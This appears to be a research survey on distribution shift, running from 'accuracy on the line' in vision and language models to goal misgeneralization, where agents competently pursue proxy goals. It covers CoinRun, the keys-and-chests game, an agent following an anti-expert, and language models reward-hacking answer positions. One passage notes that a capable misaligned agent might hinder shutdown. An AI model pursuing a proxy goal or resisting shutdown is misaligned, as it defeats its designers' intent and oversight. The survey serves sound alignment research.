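One large exception is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. The task is to tell whether an image contains tumour tissue, and the shifted images come from a new hospital with different staining and imaging. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on images from the new one. They tested random-feature models as well as neural networks. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) only reduced it.

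The scatter in Camelyon17 may be partly due to images from the same slide resembling each other, which gives the test set less independent information than the same number of unrelated images would. When the researchers imitated this in CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few images, the scatter increased far more than when they did the same to the training set.

Image noise gave a cleaner test of the theory. Adding noise of equal strength in all directions to CIFAR-10 images reduced R² to 0.44, while noise with the same covariance as the images gave an R² of 0.93.

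Suppose, for example, that two linear classifiers are both 95% accurate, one using a direction with variance 1 and the other a direction with variance 0.01. In each case the class centres are 1.645 standard deviations from the boundary. Adding noise of variance 0.1 in every direction lowers the first classifier's accuracy only to 94%, but lowers the second's to 69%, because the noise is ten times the original variance in its direction. Noise that matches the covariance of the data would raise both variances by the same percentage and leave the two classifiers equally accurate. In the regression formulas, too, variance added along weak directions does the most damage.

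Pretraining, in which a model learns from another dataset first, has less regular effects. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images were more accurate on both distributions and stayed on the original lines. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, pretrained networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch and fit it more closely, with an R² of 0.881 against 0.536. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet contains a wider range of camera angles than the wildlife photographs do, so pretraining could prepare a network for cameras in new positions. Satellite images are all taken from directly overhead, which would explain why pretraining did not change their line. In terms of the Gaussian theorem, the pretraining data can contain information about Δ, in which case θ and Δ are no longer independent.

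Networks pretrained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 with no further training also deviated from the linear trend, losing less accuracy on the new test set than it would predict. Their training should not have favoured either test set, since it used data from neither distribution, but they still did somewhat worse on the new one. So part of the usual loss seems to come from fitting the training distribution, and part from the new images being harder for these methods.

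We can also easily build a classifier that deliberately departs from the line. The 95% classifier from the Gaussian example gets 87.5% after the shift. If we replace half of its answers with coin flips, its accuracy falls to 72.5% on the old data and 68.8% on the new data, where the line predicts 66.2%. The mixture counts as more robust by this measure because it lies above the line, even though it is less accurate than the original classifier on both datasets.

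### Lines in recent vision and language models

Language models have their own version of the pattern. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined more than 6,000 checkpoints and compared losses instead of accuracies. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text or, for a question-answering test, how little probability it gives the correct answer. Loss on one dataset predicted loss on another through the relation

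(loss on dataset 2 − its floor) = K × (loss on dataset 1 − its floor)ᵃ,

where each floor is the lowest loss that a model with that pretraining data could reach, and K and a are fitted constants. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line. It described the results well even on a multiple-choice test where the model never beat chance, though it was less exact for models early in training.

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Changing the model's size had little or no effect on it, and replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, shifted it only slightly. This agrees with the image experiments, in which architecture rarely mattered and pretraining sometimes did. However, the text comparisons were between general text collections and standard tests, without a matched pair of original and shifted data, and many of the models were small, with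 around 420 million parameters.

Other recent work corrects for the correlation. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines whether language models that do well on one out-of-domain test also do well on another, after removing the effect of in-domain performance. Without this step, the correlation between the two tests would mostly reflect which models are better overall. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applies a similar correction to image classifiers. Larger models lost less accuracy under its shifts, but their higher in-distribution accuracy explained the advantage. In one family of models, size had a modest negative correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy (−0.36) once in-distribution accuracy was held fixed.

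The most serious recent challenge is that averaging over a test set can hide examples on which the usual relation reverses, so that models with higher accuracy on the old data tend to have lower accuracy on the new. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched each shifted test set for such examples. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over the whole test set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. For a set of wildlife photographs, it was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on about a sixth of the images.

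A search for negative correlations could find some by luck, so the researchers chose the examples with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The correlation for X-rays remained negative even when the two groups had different architectures. The chosen examples were not simply the hardest ones, for which the correlation was near zero. In the other datasets, the subsets with a negative correlation were smaller, ranging from about half of a collection of online comments to 6% of a set of drawings and photographs.

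Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, did not show the reversal when Salaudeen and colleagues tested them on the same subsets without further training. Their correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because the models had not trained specifically on either distribution and may have seen both, since many of the datasets are public.

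A direct test of misleading cues gave a different result. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, asked open vision-language models whether particular objects were present in an image. Some questions were about random objects, and others were about absent objects that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room. Across 18 models, the rank correlation between error on the random questions and how often a model reported the suggested objects was −0.15, so the first was almost no help in predicting the second.

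Mohammad and Younis model the error on new data as

source error + (reliance on the cue) × (share of questions on which the cue misleads).

Editing images so that the cue points to the wrong answer shows how much a model relies on it. If all models relied on the cue equally, their errors would still lie on a line after the shift. When reliance varies between models and is only weakly related to ordinary error, the line gradually disappears as misleading questions become more common. Reliance plays much the same role here as the cosine does in the Gaussian theorem. In a pre-registered test on two image collections where most questions were misleading, choosing a model by this formula instead of by source error alone reduced the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%. There was no such improvement on a third collection.

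Lines persist in recent models, but whether they appear depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on misleading features, and prove that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show a line, which suggests that these benchmarks do not test for such reliance. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, find that noisy data and irrelevant features are enough to make the line slope downward.

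### Correlation, a small drop and the intended aim

Accuracy on the line means that, across a collection of models, those that are more accurate before a shift are also more accurate after it. This does not imply that a good model loses little accuracy in the shift, or that it still does what its designers wanted.

Performance can drop a lot even when the correlation is perfect. In the random-feature table, all the points lie exactly on a line, but the widest model's squared error is about twice as large on the shifted inputs. The Gaussian theorem also allows any positive slope. With a slope of 0.1, a classifier with 99% accuracy would fall to 59%, and its accuracy would be just as predictable. A small drop doesn't show that a classifier is good either, since one that guesses at random loses no accuracy.

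Whether a model keeps its intended aim is harder to discuss, because none of these papers measures aims. What follows is an inference, with an invented example. Suppose that engineers want classifiers that detect a disease in X-rays. A printed tag on each image happens to agree with the diagnosis in 95% of the training images and in 80% of the images from a new hospital. Every classifier ignores the lungs and reads the tag, and each reads it correctly with some probability q, whatever the diagnosis. Then

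in-distribution accuracy = 0.05 + 0.9q, out-of-distribution accuracy = 0.2 + 0.6q.

A classifier with q = 0.7 gets 68% in the old hospital and 62% in the new one, one with q = 0.9 gets 86% and 74%, and one that reads the tag perfectly gets 95% and 80%. These points lie on a straight line, which bends only slightly on the probit scale. Classifiers that do better in the old hospital also do better in the new one, yet none of them detects the disease. If the tag were equally reliable in both hospitals, accuracy would not drop at all, even though the classifiers would still be reading tags.

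The engineers can see the problem only by looking separately at the images where tag and diagnosis disagree. On these images a classifier's accuracy is 1 − q, so the classifiers that read the tag best do worst. On the other 80% of the new images accuracy is q, and this larger group makes the overall line slope upward. Salaudeen and colleagues found the same pattern in real X-rays, with a rising line overall and a falling line in a subset, although they could not fully identify the features their classifiers used.

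## The case that skills and goals fail separately

The classifiers in the X-ray example read printed tags as well in the new hospital as in the old one, but reading tags was the wrong task. Many alignment researchers distinguish this kind of failure from a breakdown in skill. They argue that it can do more harm and may get worse as a system becomes more capable.

### From one measure of robustness to two

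Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made the distinction for one type of system in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer because it searches through settings of a network's weights. It could also produce a network that is an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer has its own objective, but training selects the network only for its outputs, so that objective only has to agree with the intended one on the training data.

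One example is an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent trying to reach a door earns the same reward there as one trying to reach something red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might navigate reliably to the red objects. Its capabilities would then have generalized, but its objective would not have.

Sometimes the training data contain enough information to identify the right objective, but training still cannot select for it. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the light, not the button. But an optimizer that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light both press the button as often as they can, so training based only on behaviour cannot select between them.

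The companion note *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) represents the distinction with two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment. Robustness is usually treated as a single quantity, measured by the difference between a system's performance before and after a shift, and more robustness is always considered better. Mikulik argued that robust capabilities are good only to the extent that robust alignment matches them, and that for some systems total confusion in a new situation might be preferable to competence. He conceded that the two axes have no obvious measure, whereas the single quantity is easy to measure.

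Readers discussed this problem in the comments on *2-D Robustness*. One suggested inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour after the shift, then counting how many training steps a new system needs to do equally well on that function. Another pointed out that if an observer assumes a poor planner plans perfectly, the inferred reward will differ from the planner's actual reward, so a lack of skill will look like an odd goal. The same commenter thought that extra information, such as what the system can do after fine-tuning, often resolves this in practice.

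### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments, using Procgen, a set of simple video games with automatically generated levels, so that an agent has to learn general skills instead of memorizing a route. Their agents were neural networks that took only the pixels on the screen as input and trained with reinforcement learning on 100,000 levels.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. (The part of the network that chooses actions and the part that estimates value seem to have learned different proxies.)

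The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than the researchers calculated an agent would if it could not see the coin, so the coin had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found less sign of this influence, since their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. In their version, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

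A little variety does not always help so much. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in the upper right corner during training, and the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. The agent did better with larger regions, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Another version of the maze removed position as a cue. The agent learned to reach a yellow line that appeared in random places, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the path to the gem. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, which can't be determined from the training reward.

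*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) gives reasons for caution about this result. The original software shrank the images before passing them to the agent, which made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most of the first 100 still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, some agents strongly preferred the line and others the gem, although only the random seed differed between their training runs.

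Their explanation is based on how computers store colour. Yellow combines the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect a yellow gem but cannot see a pure red line against a black background. The data fit this explanation fairly well. On black backgrounds, agents' preference for green lines over red ones accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference for the yellow gem over the red line. If this explanation is right, some of these agents chose the gem because they could not see the red line, more than because they had a goal of collecting yellow things. That makes their failure harder to classify as one of goals.

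In the keys-and-chests game, the proxy goal of collecting keys is a means to the intended goal of opening chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, half of them useless, before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

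### One agent that fails in both ways

A single agent, built by another research team for a different purpose, shows the contrast between the two failures most clearly. It moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit five coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It receives a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

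Shah and colleagues tested this agent in two new situations. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. It scored far below a random policy, which usually earns 0 or 1. The agent receives its past rewards as input, so it had the information needed to detect the problem.

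This case is persuasive because nobody designed the agent to fail, and because it scores worse than an agent with no skill. But it doesn't show that agents of this kind naturally learn to follow a partner, because the training included an extra task of predicting the partner's position, although following the partner earned no reward in itself.

In another of their experiments, agents pursued the wrong goal to varying degrees. Agents in a small grid world were rewarded for collecting apples and penalized for colliding with monsters, and could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters. Some agents trained in games of 25 steps, where monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In games of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. They still collected some apples, but they collected fewer apples and more shields than agents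 trained on long games. Agents trained in games of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained in games of 200.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by asking what best explains an agent's behaviour after a shift. One explanation is an "agent", which acts to obtain some reward R. The other is a "device", which follows a fixed rule d from observations to actions. The behaviour is a trajectory τ, meaning the sequence of states and actions in one run. Its probability under each explanation is an average over all the possible rewards or rules, weighted by how plausible each was in advance:

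p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · (prior probability of R), summed over rewards R,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · (prior probability of d), summed over rules d.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is greater than p_device on average. The first formula also shows which goal the behaviour suggests, since some rewards make the trajectory more probable than others.

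The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid, where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. The "agents" headed for their goal but occasionally moved at random. The "devices" chose each move according to what was directly in front of them, such as a wall or an empty square. In the table, a lower negative log-probability means a better fit.

| Path | Fit as agent (−log p) | Fit as device (−log p) | Probability that it is an agent |
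|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the goal's old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, except along one memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The measure classifies the path to the wrong square as goal-directed and the random wandering as a breakdown, as intended. But the researchers constructed these paths by rule to imitate the two failures, rather than taking them from a trained network. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to define. In the video games, they proposed a plausible wrong goal for each agent and checked that its behaviour fitted that goal.

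Shah and colleagues provisionally define a system as capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to perform the task well there would be quick compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning could be brief further training or just a better prompt. The system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization requires that, in the test setting, the system has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with another goal and not with the intended one.

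| | Agent-and-device definition | Quick-tuning definition |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Reinforcement learning | Any learning system |
| Sign of competence | Pursuit of some reward explains the behaviour better than a fixed rule does | Quick tuning would produce the intended behaviour |
| Sign of a wrong goal | Low reward after the shift | The system performs another task well and the intended one badly |
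| Goal represented inside the model | Not required | Not required |

The quick-tuning definition needs no reward signal, so Shah and colleagues can apply it to a language model that learns only from examples in its prompt, and even to a flight-booking assistant with three adjustable weights. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. It did well on new expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given "6 + 2", which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. It could still do the arithmetic, and its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question first.

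The same system can be classified differently under the two definitions. A CoinRun agent whose network could not detect coins without long retraining would run skilfully to the end of the level but earn little, which is goal misgeneralization under the agent-and-device definition. Under the quick-tuning definition, it would be a capability failure, because the agent could not easily have learned to collect the coin. Some of the agents with a blind spot for red may be in the same position. The classification depends on how much retraining counts as quick, and Shah and colleagues set no threshold. For their own examples, they require only that the system visibly retain clear capabilities.

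A later definition, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), also requires an agent to remain robustly capable in the new situation. The paper shows that if the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal outside that environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a theorem about a different training method. It calls a shift "proxy-distinguishing" if such ambiguous situations dominate in training but not in deployment.

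Ambiguity makes this failure possible but not certain. Langosco and colleagues list two necessary conditions: training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must agree with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Whether the agent then learns the proxy depends on the inductive biases of the network and training method. The researchers expect the agent to learn the proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or provides more frequent rewards, as keys did in the game with chests.

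### How better skills can make things worse

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a planner that compares imagined sequences of actions and chooses the one with the highest predicted score. If its scoring module is biased, the planner can do worse as its predictions improve. Better predictions should reduce its capability failures, but they can also lead it to high-scoring bad outcomes that a less accurate planner would have missed. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann conclude that methods which usually improve generalization may be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong.

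Hubinger and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a cleaning robot has the objective of minimizing the amount of stuff in existence. The robot cleans well because it mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. If it later learns that the dirt has only moved, it will stop cleaning.

An invented example based on the coloured spheres illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose an agent always tries to follow its partner. With probability c it reaches the partner's next sphere, and otherwise it gets lost and reaches none. A correct sphere is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, so the agent's average reward per attempt is c with an expert partner and −c with an anti-expert. If further training raises c from 0.5 to 0.9, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9 with the expert and falls from −0.5 to −0.9 with the anti-expert. If many such agents were plotted with one of these rewards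 on each axis, the points would fall exactly on a downward-sloping line.

Shah and colleagues observed something similar in an agent that learned continuously while chopping down trees for reward. The trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement increased its reward. As its skill grew, it cleared nearly all the trees, and its reward dropped almost to zero and stayed there for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When trees could not grow back after the last one fell, the agent never recovered. Shah and colleagues interpret this as the agent pursuing the wrong goal, chopping as fast as possible, which had led to the same behavior as the intended goal, chopping sustainably, while the agent was unskilled. The agent could equally have lacked foresight, since it had never experienced a shortage of trees.

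The argument about harm rests on the same reasoning. According to Langosco and colleagues, an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas a capability failure risks only accidents. Mikulik adds that a sufficiently capable agent might hinder attempts to shut it down. The anti-expert experiment supports part of this argument, because an agent that followed the anti-expert did worse than one acting at random. The CoinRun results don't support it, because an agent that runs past the coin earns 0, the same as one that falls into a pit, and sometimes hits the coin by accident. Competent pursuit of a wrong goal does more damage than a breakdown only if it leads to worse states, and a breakdown can also cause a serious accident if the system is controlling a car.

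### How common is this outside designed tests?

The obvious weakness of most of these demonstrations is that researchers chose a proxy, made it agree with the reward in training and then separated the two. Shah and colleagues concede that many of their examples "were deliberately designed to display goal misgeneralization" and so reveal little about how likely it is in practice. They present only two examples as ones they did not design, the agent that follows its partner and InstructGPT, an early chatbot that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They are unsure whether InstructGPT's behavior counts as goal misgeneralization. The people rating its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such advice.

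Some later work has the same limitation, because it also induces the failure on purpose. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) recreates the CoinRun experiment with language models by training them on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always A, and the models learn to choose by position. This extends the demonstration to another type of system.

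Brown and Young (2026) take a more systematic approach in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Although nothing in the training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, the agents usually showed coherent preferences in these new situations. A single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting.

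Shape influenced these agents more than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the random seed can reverse a preference, so there is stronger evidence that the agents' preferences are generally coherent than there is for any individual agent's preferences.

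Brown and Young also use a simple linear model to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. An object with features φ has the value φ·Sw, where the ten numbers in w change during training and the fixed matrix S determines how easily each feature gains value. Training on a goal moves w in a single direction until the goal reaches a set value. Suppose, for illustration, that S gives shape twice the weight of colour and that w starts at zero. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has 4/5 of the red cross's value and a red ring has 1/5. The full model, fitted only to agents with one training stage, successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two.

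Evidence from language models points the other way. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is random. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias, while one that picks different wrong answers has a lot of variance. They treat bias as a sign of a wrong goal and variance as a sign of incoherence.

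In the 2025 models that Hägele and colleagues tested, variance accounted for a larger share of the error when the reasoning or the sequence of actions was longer. This held for science questions, programming tasks and tests of safety-related behaviour. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

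These results weaken the assumption that a capable system's failures will be coherent, but they do not measure how often goals misgeneralize. Bias includes ordinary ignorance, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time because it lacks a fact. The tests also did not separate a proxy from the goal it stood in for during training. The CoinRun agent would have shown no problem on levels with the coin at the end, because reaching the end also meant reaching the coin. Finally, variance can make up a larger share of the error even as both variance and bias shrink. If the total error falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the share of variance rises from 50% to 80%, variance falls from 0.2 to 0.08 and bias from 0.2 to 0.02.

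## Whether the theory's assumptions exclude the cases where goals fail

Moving the coin in CoinRun changes how often each kind of level appears, but touching the coin still earns the reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* models goal misgeneralization in general this way. The reward is a fixed function of the agent's situation and actions, and the shift from training to deployment changes only the probabilities of the levels, where a level is one setting of the environment, such as the layout of a maze and the position of the cheese in it.

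In regression terms, the level is the input and the best plan for it is the correct output. The best plan for any given level is the same before and after the shift, so this is a covariate shift in the strict sense. It would not be one if the agent could not see the coin. Running to the end would then be the best response to the screen in training but perhaps not after the shift, so the correct output for the same input could change.

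Covariate-shift theory should therefore apply to the moved coin, unless its theorems rule the case out through their other assumptions. Four assumptions matter here.

| Assumption | What happens when the coin moves |
|---|---|
| Training inputs vary in every direction, or cover the test inputs | Fails: coin and end of level never separate in training |
| The target is random, with no preferred direction | Fails: the reward depends on one feature, the coin |
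| The shift is independent of the trained model | Holds literally, but the shift separates the very features an agent may have confused |
| Test inputs do not depend on the model's actions | Fails: the agent's moves determine what it sees next |

### Training inputs that cover the test inputs

Tripuraneni and colleagues require the covariance matrix of the training inputs, Σ, to be positive definite, which means that the inputs vary at least a little in every direction. Take two linear rules with weight vectors w and v. On training inputs that average zero, the mean squared difference between their predictions is

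(w − v)ᵀΣ(w − v).

If Σ is positive definite, this is greater than zero for any two different rules, so enough data will always tell them apart. The assumption excludes perfect proxies, such as a coin that is always at the end of the level. The distance between the coin and the end then never varies, so a rule based on the coin's position and a rule based on the end's position agree on all the training data, however much there is.

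*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines the corresponding situation for agents. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both under every training distribution. The goals diverge substantially if, after some shift, every policy that is best for the second goal is very poor for the first, though the definition sets no threshold for "very poor". When both conditions hold, a training method that might return any optimal agent might return one that pursues the second goal after the shift. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because such an agent is also optimal in training.

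The paper's example is a model that learns from a human engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's opinion give the same answers there. The answers differ later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer does make mistakes in training, and the model can learn their pattern, every agent that is optimal in training predicts the engineer's opinion rather than correctness.

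D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction for ordinary predictors in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In a structural failure, the best predictor on the training distribution has to use a misleading feature. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things the photograph did not show, so ignoring the ink would have lowered accuracy. In an underspecified failure, a sound predictor would do just as well in training as unsound ones, so the data cannot distinguish between them.

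D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example of underspecification is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious period. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a ten-day infectious period gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with a two-day period. Both fit the early data equally well, but in the standard model the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once and the second with 4.5%. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of transmission rate and infectious period whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, even though they had generated the data from the same model they were fitting.

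The failure with the moved coin is a case of underspecification, since an agent that seeks the coin also does perfectly in training. The random seed alone can then determine what kind of agent results from training, as it did in the mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek.

### When the proxy is almost perfect

Feng and colleagues replace full variation with a limit on the density ratio, but a perfect proxy makes this ratio infinite. If a share α of training levels separate the coin from the end, and all test levels do, then no level is more than 1/α times as common in testing as in training, so the ratio is bounded. However, the bound on test error grows at least in proportion to the largest ratio. When α is 1%, an average training error of 0.01 is compatible with an average test error of 1.

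The central theorem of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows that a proxy-seeking agent can cause a loss on this scale. The theorem divides levels into two kinds. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than C, where returns (total rewards) run from 0 to 1. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. Training may end with any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best possible.

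If α ≤ ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short on the intended goal by more than βC. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels. With α = ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, its average loss is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.72 in deployment.

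The theorem does not estimate how likely training is to find such a policy. To estimate this, the researchers trained agents in three kinds of maze, varying α from 0.001% to 10% of levels. The cheese was usually in the top-left corner in the first kind and on a dish in the second. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests game. Standard training, which samples levels from a fixed distribution, produced proxy-seeking agents in the corner and keys mazes until α reached about 10%. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent the failure. The failing agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels and collected plenty of proxy reward on distinguishing ones, so they had not simply lost their skills.

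More training helped a little, as we would expect from the theorem if longer training reduces the tolerance. In the dish maze with α at 0.1%, agents gradually stopped following the proxy after 200 million steps. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps helped less than 200 million steps of the paper's alternative method usually did.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

That alternative relies on regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. An adversary looks for levels where regret is high, and the agent trains on them. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so these otherwise rare levels become common in its training.

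In the ideal version, the agent minimizes its worst-case regret. If it comes within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best possible under any distribution of levels. The proof assumes the agent can see which level it is in. A single policy can then be optimal in every level, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero. If the agent sees only part of the level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee can weaken.

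An adversary that only looked for low returns would not work, because it would choose unsolvable levels. When the researchers tried this in the corner maze, the agents did not become competent at anything. The cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the adversary's levels for most values of α, compared with 18% of ordinary training levels with the cheese in the corner.

Practical versions of the regret method estimate regret from the agent's attempts and store high-regret levels. All of them prevented the failure in the corner maze when α was 1%. The strongest version also made altered copies of stored levels and calculated the best possible return exactly. It worked in all three mazes at every positive α tested.

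Without the exact calculation, the same version did worse than standard training in the keys maze. It treated the highest return achieved so far in a level as the best possible, but agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests. It therefore underestimated regret in those levels, which were the ones that mattered.

When α was zero, the method worked only if the alterations could turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, for example by moving the cheese. The method needs a source of the missing inputs and a correct reward for them. In regression terms, it adds variation along a direction in which the training data had none.

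### A target with no preferred direction

Tripuraneni and colleagues say that their random target is a common choice in the field and simplifies the analysis by separating the target from the geometry of the inputs. But a proxy is a feature related in a particular way to a particular target, and averaging over targets removes such relations. With random weights, for example, a correlation between floor area and ceiling height would have no effect on the house-price error on average.

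Letting the number of dimensions grow without limit has an even larger effect. In 512 dimensions, the size of Tripuraneni and colleagues' simulations, a single direction with average test variance accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in the target. A model that ignored this direction would have almost the same error as one that got it right. The theorem also caps the test variance along each direction, so the contribution of any single direction vanishes in the limit. If the goal and the proxy differ along one direction, confusing them has no effect on the limiting error.

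Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that averaging over targets is not strictly necessary, since the error for one random target is close to the average. The result therefore covers nearly every target drawn this way, but a reward that depends only on a coin is not a typical draw.

### A shift chosen without regard to the model

The shift to levels with moved coins does not depend on any agent's weights, because a researcher could list all those levels before training any agent. The shift is also not random, because it separates two features that were correlated in training. The Gaussian theorem of Miller and colleagues covers only random directions. Tripuraneni and colleagues allow any fixed test covariance but average the error over the random features, which hides differences between individual models.

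D'Amour and colleagues calculated how large those differences can be in random-feature regression with a linear target, as the numbers of examples, features and input dimensions grow together. In this limit, two models trained on the same data with independently drawn features have the same in-distribution error, but their predictions are nearly orthogonal, or as close to orthogonal as two functions with that error can be.

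The researchers then added the same vector to every test input. It was short compared with a typical input, and they chose it to harm one of the models. That model's error roughly tripled, while the error of a model with independently drawn features hardly changed. Simulations in 80 dimensions, averaged over 50 runs, agreed with the calculation. On a plot with in-distribution error on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution error on the vertical axis, one model would be directly above the other.

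The calculation shows that two models can perform equally well in training but have quite different weaknesses. It does not show a goal failure, and there is no particular reason to expect an ordinary environment to contain a shift aimed at one set of random features.

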